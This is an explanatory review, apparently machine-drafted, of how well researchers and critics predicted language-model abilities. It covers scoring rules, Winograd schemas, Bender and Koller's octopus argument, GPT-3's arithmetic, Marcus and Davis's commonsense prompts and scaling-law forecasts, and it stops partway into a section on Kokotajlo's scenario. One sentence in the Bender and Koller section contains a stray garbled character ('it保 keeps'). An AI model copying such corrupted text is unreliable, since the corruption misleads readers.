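# How well researchers and critics have predicted what language models can do

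## How predictions about language models are made and scored

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, using patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, is the best-known product built on one. Since 2019, researchers, critics and outsiders have publicly predicted what these models would or would not be able to do, from adding two numbers to proving famous theorems, and many of those predictions can now be checked. Some people based their predictions on how the models work, while others extended the trend in what the models could already do. Comparing both kinds of prediction with what happened can show whether understanding how the models work makes people better at forecasting what they will do.

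### What a language model does

A language model's basic operation is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the model as taking in a sequence of tokens and returning a probability for each token that might follow. A separate procedure picks one, the program adds it to the sequence, and the step repeats.

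The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, when it works through text one word at a time and predicts the next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the word that followed gets a higher probability in similar contexts. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares this process to autocomplete. A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use because, when given an instruction, it tends to continue the text as if the instruction were the opening of a longer document.

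After a language model's initial training, developers train it further by showing it good answers to imitate or by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, attributes an increasing share of recent progress to this later training and to extra computing power when the model is used. Much of that computing power goes into a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, first appeared in late 2024.

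Later training changes the weights set in pretraining, so it produces a different model rather than adding a filter to the old one. Companies then connect the model to search engines, code interpreters and stores of notes. Lin argues that "just autocomplete" is a fair description of the pretraining objective but a poor one of the finished system. Anyone who predicts what "a next-word predictor" can do has to decide whether the term means the pretrained model or the finished system.

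A prompt, the text a user supplies, can bring out a skill that pretraining has already produced. Bowman's example is the unfinished sentence "The translation of 'cat' in French is", whose natural continuation is the translation. The wording of a prompt can greatly change how well a model does, without any retraining. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) gave a model arithmetic word problems from a set called MultiArith, and it got 17.7% right. With the words "Let's think step by step" placed before each answer, the same model got 78.7%. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports 57.5% for "Let's think" and 82.0% for a longer phrase found by automated search.

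A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, and even weaker evidence that the next model will lack it. Bowman notes that a model may consistently fail a task that another model, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well.

### What a prediction rests on and how much it claims

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts AI forecasts by method, including causal models, trend lines, philosophical argument and opinion. For forecasts about language models, three broader categories of mechanism, extrapolation and judgement are enough.

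A mechanism-based prediction starts from how developers build or train a model. For example, a critic might argue that a model cannot do arithmetic because it only predicts words. Such an argument assumes that the model works in a certain way and that working this way rules out the skill. The first premise is usually true, so the argument depends mostly on the second, which seldom comes with a proof.

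Behavioural extrapolation extends a trend in measured performance without a theory of what produces it. Armstrong and colleagues' prime example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power. Without a theory, a forecaster cannot say when the trend will stop or whether it will carry over to another quantity.

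Some predictions rest on unaided judgement, which is a forecaster's sense of what is likely, without a mechanism or trend line to support it. Casual remarks and most survey answers are predictions of this kind.

The basis of a prediction is separate from the expertise of the person making it, and confusing the two has already produced one false result. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates for human-level AI, and they repeated the finding in a 2014 paper. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the result to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the column as a list of who was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil was counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

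Predictions also differ in how much they rule out. The strongest form is "never", which a single success refutes but no number of failures can confirm. "Not with this method" is weaker because success by another method doesn't refute it, so scoring it requires deciding what counts as the method. For example, people could disagree about whether a language model has added if it writes a short program that does the sum. In a spring 2022 survey that Bowman cites, 51% of language-technology researchers agreed that some important problems would need strong built-in structure designed by experts. This is a claim about method, and nobody could score it without first deciding which problems are important and what counts as built-in. "Not by this date" is the weakest form, and it can be settled once the date arrives.

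### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule grades a forecast by turning the stated probability and the outcome into a number, since a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance is not simply wrong if it happens. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the two most common rules, the Brier score and the log score, to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is at most zero, and higher is better.

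Suppose A gives an event 10% and B gives it 2%.

| | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10%) | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| B (2%) | 0.96 | −3.91 | 0.0004 | −0.02 |

Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 10% chance, forecaster B gives it 2%, and it happens. A's Brier score is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and B's is (1 − 0.02)² = 0.96. Both scores are poor and fairly close together, because the Brier score depends on the distance between forecast and outcome, and 10% and 2% are both far from 100%. The log score separates the two forecasts more clearly because it depends on their ratio. A scores −2.30 and B scores −3.91, and the difference is the natural logarithm of five because A gave the event five times the probability that B did. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecast of 0.1% would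 have scored −6.91, and a forecast of zero, which is what a claim of impossibility means if taken literally, would have scored minus infinity.

Both rules are strictly proper, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines as meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they really believe. For the Brier score, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) derives an expected score of γ² + p(1 − p) when the true probability is p and the forecaster states p + γ. The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is smallest when γ is zero. Marking forecasts only as right or wrong lacks this property. A and B would count as equally mistaken because both are on the same side of 50%.

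The two rules can rank forecasters differently. The Brier score treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, while Machete shows that the log score favours whoever erred towards more uncertainty. If A and B give probabilities of 10% and 2% to each of a long run of similar events, and 5.5% of them happen, B is closer to the truth and wins on the Brier score. A wins on the log score because it penalises B so heavily for each event that happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which deals with rare events, suggests the Brier score for cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. The log score is more revealing for AI, where the interesting errors involve events that people thought very unlikely.

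One event cannot show that A is the better forecaster, because B would have scored better on both rules if the event had not happened. Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, takes many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they rate at 10% should happen.

### Forecasts of a number

Many forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. The forecaster spreads probability over the possible scores, and the usual summary is the percentile at which the true result fell, which is the share of that probability assigned to lower scores. A result at the 50th percentile matches the forecaster's median, while one at the 99th is higher than the forecaster thought likely. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) grades the author's own forecasts this way. The result on MATH,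 a set of competition mathematics problems, fell at the 41st percentile, slightly below the median forecast. The result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, fell at the 66th, slightly above it.

A credible interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the result. A 90% interval should miss one time in ten. Intervals that miss much more often are too narrow, and Steinhardt says that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. Misses also tend to cluster, because one new model can raise the scores on several benchmarks at once. Two bad misses in the same summer may therefore come from the same mistake.

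A forecast's accuracy means little without a baseline. Two forecasts that take no skill serve as baselines: that nothing will change, and that the recent trend will continue. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40% last year and is 50% now. The no-change baseline for next year is 50% and the trend baseline is 60%. If the result is 70%, a forecaster who predicted 62% was off by 8 points, which is much better than the no-change baseline (off by 20) but only slightly better than the trend baseline (off by 10). The trend baseline becomes unreliable at saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Many leading benchmarks reach saturation less than two years after release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted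 and researchers checked.

For yes-or-no questions, the no-change baseline is "models still can't do it", which is hard to beat over short periods. A sceptic who predicts every January that models will fail a certain test that year will be wrong only in the year they first pass it.

### Four verdicts

Most public predictions carry no probability, so they can only be scored as right or wrong. A prediction is right if what it described happened as stated, and wrong if it did not. If the prediction had a deadline, an event that happens a year late still counts as a miss. The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* has examples of both right and wrong predictions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of an agreed set of tasks by the end of 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one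 of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. Scored as a probability, his forecast was a milder miss, because its Brier score is 0.36 and a forecast of 100% would have scored 1, the worst possible.

Some predictions are right about the model tested but wrong about its successors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, and Armstrong and colleagues find his criticism remarkably prescient about the programs of the day, which could not cope with ambiguous language. But Dreyfus also wrote that "the boundary may be near", and did not foresee that researchers would develop new methods. With language models, a critic typically publishes a prompt that a current model gets wrong and concludes that models of this kind will always get it wrong. Anyone can confirm the failure,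 and reporting it is not in itself a prediction. If a later model gets the prompt right, the critic still deserves credit for the observation, but the failed prediction counts against the reasoning behind it.

Other claims are not resolvable. John Searle argued in 1980, using his Chinese room thought experiment, that a computer could behave exactly as a human does and still understand nothing, so no model's performance could count against his claim. More often, a claim is hard to resolve because it is loosely worded. Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure, but a grader who counted lines might reach a different conclusion.

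Who grades a prediction can matter as much as how it is worded. Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them. The volunteers made 531 assessments, judging the statement true or weakly true in 42% of them, false or weakly false in 46%, and impossible to classify in 11%. In his own reviews, Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions correct in one case and 127 of 147 in another.

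### How a collection of predictions can mislead

People remember and repeat spectacular errors. Most of the graded forecasts about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated AI, but the review warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive things. A collection of critics' "it will never" statements would lean toward underestimates for much the same reason. An error count from either collection therefore depends on who was quoted as well as who was accurate. Hindsight also distorts scoring, because an outcome looks obvious once it has happened and people misremember their own forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging forecasts only by their original wording.

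Most researchers never put a forecast on record. For this reason, Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* treats surveys as the best systematic evidence of what researchers expected. Bowman knew of no precise evaluation of their informal forecasts. Steinhardt suspects that experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be correct, and that people take more care over a written number than over a casual remark. A good record among these experts therefore does not show that researchers in general predict well.

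Once a critic posts a question that a model fails, the question and its answer can end up in the next model's training data. This is called contamination, and it makes a later success on that exact question hard to interpret. Jessica Taylor allowed for it in a 2023 prediction about a puzzle that asked for twenty words containing certain repetitions. Taylor would not have been surprised to see models solve the exact prompt, but expected that they would probably still fail a similar task that was easy for humans. The prediction was wrong, which Taylor attributed to underestimating progress, especially from reasoning models. New variants of a question are a better test for both sides, because leaked answers cannot easily explain a success on them.

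Whether a forecast is judged right or wrong can depend entirely on its resolution date and rules. In one forecasting contest, the deadline for scores on the MATH benchmark was 30 June 2022. Planned Obsolescence recounts that a paper published on 29 June reported a score of 50% for a model called Minerva, when the best earlier published result was about 7%. If the paper had appeared two days later, the forecasters would have overestimated progress instead of greatly underestimating it. A year later, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using a code interpreter, and readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed over whether that result should count towards a forecasting question that was still open. One reader found nothing in the question's text to rule it out. Another cited a ban on calculators in a comment from early 2022, and argued that many of the problems no longer test mathematical problem-solving if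 a calculator is allowed.

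## 2019 to 2020: claims that predicting words could not produce arithmetic or understanding

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but often got simple facts wrong. GPT-3, its successor, followed in May 2020 and was about a hundred times larger. Critics of both models argued that a program trained to predict words could not learn arithmetic or understand anything. This argument was older than either model, and researchers had already designed a test based on it.

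### Pronoun puzzles

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed sentence pairs like this as a test of machine understanding. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example, in which city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

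A program gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Since the two sentences are nearly identical, a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right for only one of them, so it scores 50% on average. People score around 95%.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern called the puzzles in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of English text would probably not help much. For the councillors example, they thought it "wildly implausible" that the statistics of a word could point to the right answer. They expected the winning program to store facts about subjects such as space, time and emotions in a formal language and reason from them. But they wrote "so be it" if statistical methods turned out to work better.

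For several years their expectation held. Six systems entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others used stored knowledge, as Levesque and colleagues had recommended, and did no better than chance. In 2018, systems built on BERT, an early language model from Google, still scored about as well as guessing. In May 2019, a language model with extra training on similar puzzles reached 72.5%, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

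GPT-3 scored 88.3% a few months later with no extra training and no worked examples in the prompt. Its developers reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) that 132 of the schemas had been in its training data in some form. When they removed every puzzle that might have leaked, the score fell by only 2.6%, so leaked answers probably explain little of GPT-3's success. GPT-3 did worse on Winogrande, a larger and harder set of the same kind, scoring 77.7% at best against 94% for people.

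The 2012 forecast about method was therefore wrong, and two of the three people who made it, Davis and Morgenstern, have said so. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), they, Kocijan, Gary Marcus and colleagues write that language models did very well "in contrast to our expectations and predictions". They blame the assumption that a machine would need common sense to solve these puzzles because people solve them that way. Knowing how the statistical programs of 2012 worked did not help rule out a different way of solving them.

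They also deny that the models have common sense. Some of the puzzles were easier than intended, since 37 of the standard 273 can be solved with simple word associations, such as the fact that people repair roofs more often than trees. Other researchers found that scores dropped significantly when they scored more strictly and corrected for flaws in the puzzles and for leaked knowledge, although the models they tested had been specially trained for the task.

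In 2012, Levesque and colleagues claimed that anything that answered the test's questions correctly would very probably be showing behaviour that we would call thinking in a person. Davis and Morgenstern gave up that claim when models did answer correctly. They may have been right to give it up, but they did so only after a result they didn't expect.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had warned Davis of this in an email in February 2011. He expected engineers to find "clever tricks" for this one type of puzzle without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues judge that he was correct. He was right that programs would pass the test without settling whether they understood language. But he expected techniques aimed at the puzzle, and nobody designed GPT-3 to resolve pronouns. In June 2022, Davis wrote in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* that he had been "confident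 that GPT-3 would do well" on Winograd schemas.

### Bender and Koller's argument

A more general argument began in 2018, when a blog post started a long Twitter discussion about whether a program can learn meaning from text alone. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a later guide to the dispute, this discussion led the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller to write *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Their paper won a prize at the main conference on computational linguistics in July 2020.

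Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across about something outside language. They use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. Because the training data for such a system contains forms but not communicative intents, they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

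The argument's last step is its weak point. People write text about the world, so patterns in the text depend partly on how the world is, and a learner might recover some of the world's structure from them. Bender and Koller discuss a version of this objection for computer code. They imagine a model trained on all published Java code, with no information about what the programs do when they run, and argue that it could not work out a program's output. But published code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, in which case it would have more than form to work with. The dispute is over whether a model could pick up that ability through prediction alone, and their definitions do not settle it.

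The paper is best known for a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands or anything the messages mention, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, O can reply with the sort of praise B has used before, although O could not build a catapult. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. O does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot suggest anything useful, and the deception fails.

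In two appendices, Bender and Koller tried similar requests on GPT-2. One prompt was a cry for help from someone being chased by a bear and holding only sticks. GPT-2 continued it in fluent English but gave no usable advice. The other prompt was "Three plus five equals". They concluded from five completions that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

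The paper therefore makes two claims that should be judged separately. The thesis that form alone cannot yield meaning is philosophical, and no test result could refute it, because the octopus is supposed to hold a convincing conversation without understanding any of it. The claim that a text-only model cannot add three and five is a prediction about behaviour, and a single such model that can do the sum refutes it. The appendices blur the two claims by treating GPT-2's failures as support for the thesis, even though GPT-2's success would not have refuted it.

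The bear example falls somewhere in between. Current models answer that prompt with standard safety advice, such as backing away slowly and not running, so GPT-2's failure was temporary. But these models were trained on a large part of the internet, including many pages on what to do about bears, while O had read only two islanders' messages. Their success is therefore weak evidence about O, whose ignorance of bears may be due as much to the small amount of text as to anything else it lacked.

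### GPT-3's arithmetic

The prediction about sums had failed before the conference took place. Brown and colleagues published their results in May 2020, and GPT-3 was a language model in exactly Bender and Koller's sense, since its only training was to predict text. The researchers wrote ten kinds of arithmetic problem, generated 2,000 random examples of each and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. They asked each question both on its own and after some worked examples in the same prompt. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) collects the scores:

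| Problem | Correct, no examples (%) | Correct, with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.65 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 29.2 |
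| Three 1-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8) | 9.75 | 21.3 |

Worked examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition from about a third to about four-fifths, with no change to the model itself. The next largest model in the same family, which had 13 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, got two-digit sums right only half the time and the other kinds of problem less than 10% of the time. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have had some reason to think that text prediction was a poor way to learn arithmetic.

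Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching its training data for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions, searching for each with both a plus sign and the word "plus", and a similar search found 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which are typical of a calculation gone wrong and would be odd in a memorised table.

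The check is good evidence for three-digit sums, since there are a million possible additions of two numbers below 1,000 and few of them appear in any text. It is weaker evidence for two-digit sums, which the researchers did not search for. There are only 10,000 of those, so a model trained on much of the web could have seen a large share of them. The perfect score in the table is therefore less impressive than the 80% below it.

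Other researchers still suspected that models were recalling answers from memory. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) describes a small trial in which GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. Asked to add 12345678 and 8765432, it gave the same answer, when the correct one is 21111110. The researchers guessed that GPT-3 could not calculate and was recalling examples from the internet. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that models' accuracy on arithmetic is strongly correlated with how often the numbers in the question appear in text.

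These results make sense if GPT-3 had learned part of a method for addition. A pure lookup table would have failed on most three-digit sums, and a model that had learned the full procedure would not have dropped from 80% accuracy on three-digit sums to 9% on five-digit sums. In 2020, nobody knew how models compute sums internally.

The claim that "any pure LM" would be unable to produce the answer to three plus five was wrong. GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, got much harder sums right. The claim fails even if the model recalled the answer from memory, because it would still have produced it. Current models answer "eight" without difficulty, but they are weak evidence because they have had a lot of training beyond text prediction.

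Bender and Koller's paper already contains a reply to successes of this kind, which is that when O's messages make sense, it is because A can make sense of them. On this view, GPT-3 learned only that the form "eight" tends to follow the form "three plus five equals", and the reader connects those words to numbers. The reply is consistent, but it保 keeps the claim that the model lacks understanding by giving up the prediction that it could not do arithmetic. Arithmetic was also a poor example for them. A child can add by following rules for digits, without any contact with the things the numbers count, so a learner that sees only digits could in principle find the same rules.

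Some sceptics made narrower claims. In July 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker wrote that he knew of no neural network that had learned from training data alone to add or multiply numbers with many digits (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). GPT-3 had told him that the number before a million was "nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine". The scores for five-digit sums are consistent with his claim.

### Marcus and Davis's prompts

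In a January 2020 article, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 on everyday situations by giving it the openings of short stories to continue. In one, six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen. In another, the narrator had left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2 placed them at the narrator's mother's house. Marcus took such errors as a sign that predicting words does not lead to an understanding of what the words describe.

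Later that year, a contributor to the online discussion *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* tried Marcus's earlier examples on GPT-3 and reported that it "handled all of them well". The contributor wrote the questions as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly". This made correct answers a more likely continuation than Marcus's bare story openings did. The contributor concluded that GPT-3 had some common sense, though less than an adult.

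Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and one of the creators of the Winograd test, wrote new prompts for GPT-3. OpenAI had refused them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests of about 80 different prompts, nearly all run at two settings of the model. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. In one failure, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggests cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half.

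The accompanying magazine article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, said in its headline that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". The failures were real, and anyone with access could confirm that GPT-3 was unreliable. But the failure rate in these tests doesn't show how unreliable it was, because Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those it answered sensibly. They themselves call the totals "essentially meaningless". If anything, the number of successes is surprising, because GPT-3 gave a reasonable answer in 45% of the tests even though the remaining prompts had already drawn a bad answer once.

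In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and ran them on a newer version. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus objected that retesting only the failures can show where a model has improved but not where it has got worse. They were right, but their own original selection had the opposite bias, because they had left out prompts that AI Dungeon, a game running on GPT-3, got right.

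Davis and Marcus then did a proper retest. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they ran 80 prompts on the newer version and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. On the frog problem, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Their grading was strict. One answer about a customer with a bowl of soup and no spoon sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, but they counted it as a failure because it also suggested a fork. They acknowledged that bizarre answers had become much rarer and the errors subtler, which a count of successes does not capture.

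Some people also suspected that OpenAI was correcting published failures one at a time, which would be a deliberate form of contamination. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, a blog post from March 2022, describes a question about a meaningless correlation that GPT-3 had once answered with rambling explanations. When the question was tried again later, GPT-3 gave the same sensible sentence every time. But the Davis and Marcus list had been public for nearly two years when they repeated it, and the score rose by only five percentage points, which suggests that nobody had corrected those prompts in bulk.

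Current models answer the frog prompt correctly and do not treat grape juice as a poison, although they may have seen the prompts in training, since these have been online since 2020. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests ranging from everyday situations in 2020 and 2022 to mathematics and science problems for one of the first reasoning models in October 2024. Davis was looking for failures and had apparently come to expect more of them in harder material.

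Marcus and Davis were therefore right about GPT-3, and right that a newer version can fail a question that an older one answered correctly. But the broader inference, that models trained on text would keep failing such questions because they lacked an understanding of the world, proved wrong. In his December 2023 blog post *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked readers whether they had foreseen the boom in AI. Davis replied that he "didn't at all foresee it in 2010, or in 2016, or in 2019". The machine-learning researcher Misha Belkin gave a similar answer, adding that learning theory, as experts then understood it, had suggested that such progress "should have been impossible".

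### What GPT-3's developers expected

Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, also predicted limits, and their prediction has proved more accurate. They wrote that scaling up pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add a different approach. They argued that training treats every word as equally important and that the model has no experience of video or the physical world. Some of this reasoning resembles Bender and Koller's. They also reported that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, and that it could not spell words backwards at all.

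"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, listed additions that might help a model trained only to predict words, including learning goals from people, reinforcement learning and training on images. Unlike Bender and Koller, it did not name a task that such a model could never do. Developers later adopted all three additions, and reinforcement learning became the basis of reasoning models. The paper's forecast that other methods would be needed looks largely right, although it had no date and did not specify where the limits would appear. The forecasters knew in detail how the models worked and, unlike most of their critics, had just watched the same method improve across increasingly large models.

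## 2020 to 2024: what scaling curves foretold and what they missed

OpenAI had good reason to expect that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would be better. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 results, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, gave formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The formulas worked well for prediction error, but they did not cover what a model with a lower error would be able to do.

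### A formula for prediction error

Researchers call this error the loss. It is the log score used for forecasters, with the sign reversed, so lower is better. They compute it from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average it over a large amount of text.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters (another word for weights) to 1.5 billion. When a model had enough data and training, its loss L depended on its number of parameters N:

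L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076 = 0.84, a cut of about 16%, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size. Between those two sizes, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 10% to 20%.

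GPT-3 was 117 times larger than any model used to fit the formula, and its results continued the trend. This was a real test of the formula, because nobody had data from a model that large when the researchers derived it.

Kaplan and colleagues built language models themselves, but they extrapolated from a formula fitted to the models' measured behaviour, not from knowledge of how the models work. They wrote that they lacked "a solid theoretical understanding" of why the formula held.

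Their further conclusions were less accurate. They advised a developer with ten times as much compute to make the model five times larger and use only twice as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that much more of the added compute should go toward training on more data. Their model Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and similar compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the first study, unlike DeepMind's, left out the parameters that store the vocabulary.

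Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that their formulas would start to contradict each other at less than three times GPT-3's compute. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance around that point, give or take a factor of ten. Grok-2, a 2024 model, used about 35 times the compute at that point and was far more capable than GPT-3.

### What the loss leaves out

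The loss is an average over every kind of text, and a skill that matters a lot to people may affect very few tokens. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives the example of a model that picks pronouns at random. It will sometimes write that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, which any reader would notice. Yet always getting the pronoun right would lower the model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is another unit of loss). Someone who saw only the average loss could not tell whether the model had learned pronouns or something else that lowered it by the same amount.

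Kaplan and colleagues similarly wrote in their conclusion that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as the growth of an economy does not show which new technologies are behind it.

Branwen later suggested, in a comment on *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, that the loss curve is smooth because it adds up hundreds or thousands of separate improvements, each of which comes in a burst and then levels off. Scores on tasks were "wildly jumpy" by comparison. If this is correct, the smooth curve does not help predict when any one skill will arrive.

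### Branwen's essay

*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that neural networks will keep gaining new abilities as developers make them larger. Branwen had expected the gains to start running out by about 100 billion parameters, and wrote the essay after being surprised by GPT-3.

Branwen extended the curve by another factor of 1,000 in compute and estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 would have a loss of about 1.24, down from about 1.73 for GPT-3. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this estimate, because the company has published neither GPT-4's compute nor its loss on comparable text. Branwen also wrote that he did not know what such a model would learn.

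It did make one rough forecast about skills. From "eyeballing the graphs", Branwen expected many benchmarks like Winogrande, the harder set of pronoun puzzles, to fall by the time models had 10 trillion parameters. In 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, scored 85.1% and closed nearly half the gap between GPT-3 and people. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. The forecast got the trend right, and its figure of 10 trillion looks cautious, but "fall" is too vague for a firm verdict.

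Branwen was less accurate about companies. The essay called it unlikely that many organisations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In May 2022, Branwen's follow-up *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* listed several large laboratories that were by then making scaling a priority. The follow-up also forecast that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, but six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Branwen has since marked that forecast as "the most important wrong prediction" in the piece. Branwen has also marked two technical forecasts as unconfirmed, one that the largest image models would stop being fooled by images designed to trick them and the other that models would keep learning while in use. A more tentative suggestion, that automated theorem proving might be "near a phase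 transition", has held up much better.

The unfinished draft *larger language models may disappoint you*, written by a sceptic, drew the opposite conclusion about skills from the same trend. It forecast that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and "little will come of it". That forecast was wrong, since current models prove theorems. The loss curve alone could not have settled the disagreement in advance, because both views were compatible with a falling loss.

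### Kokotajlo's scenario

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote each year as the most plausible continuation of the one before, and said he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

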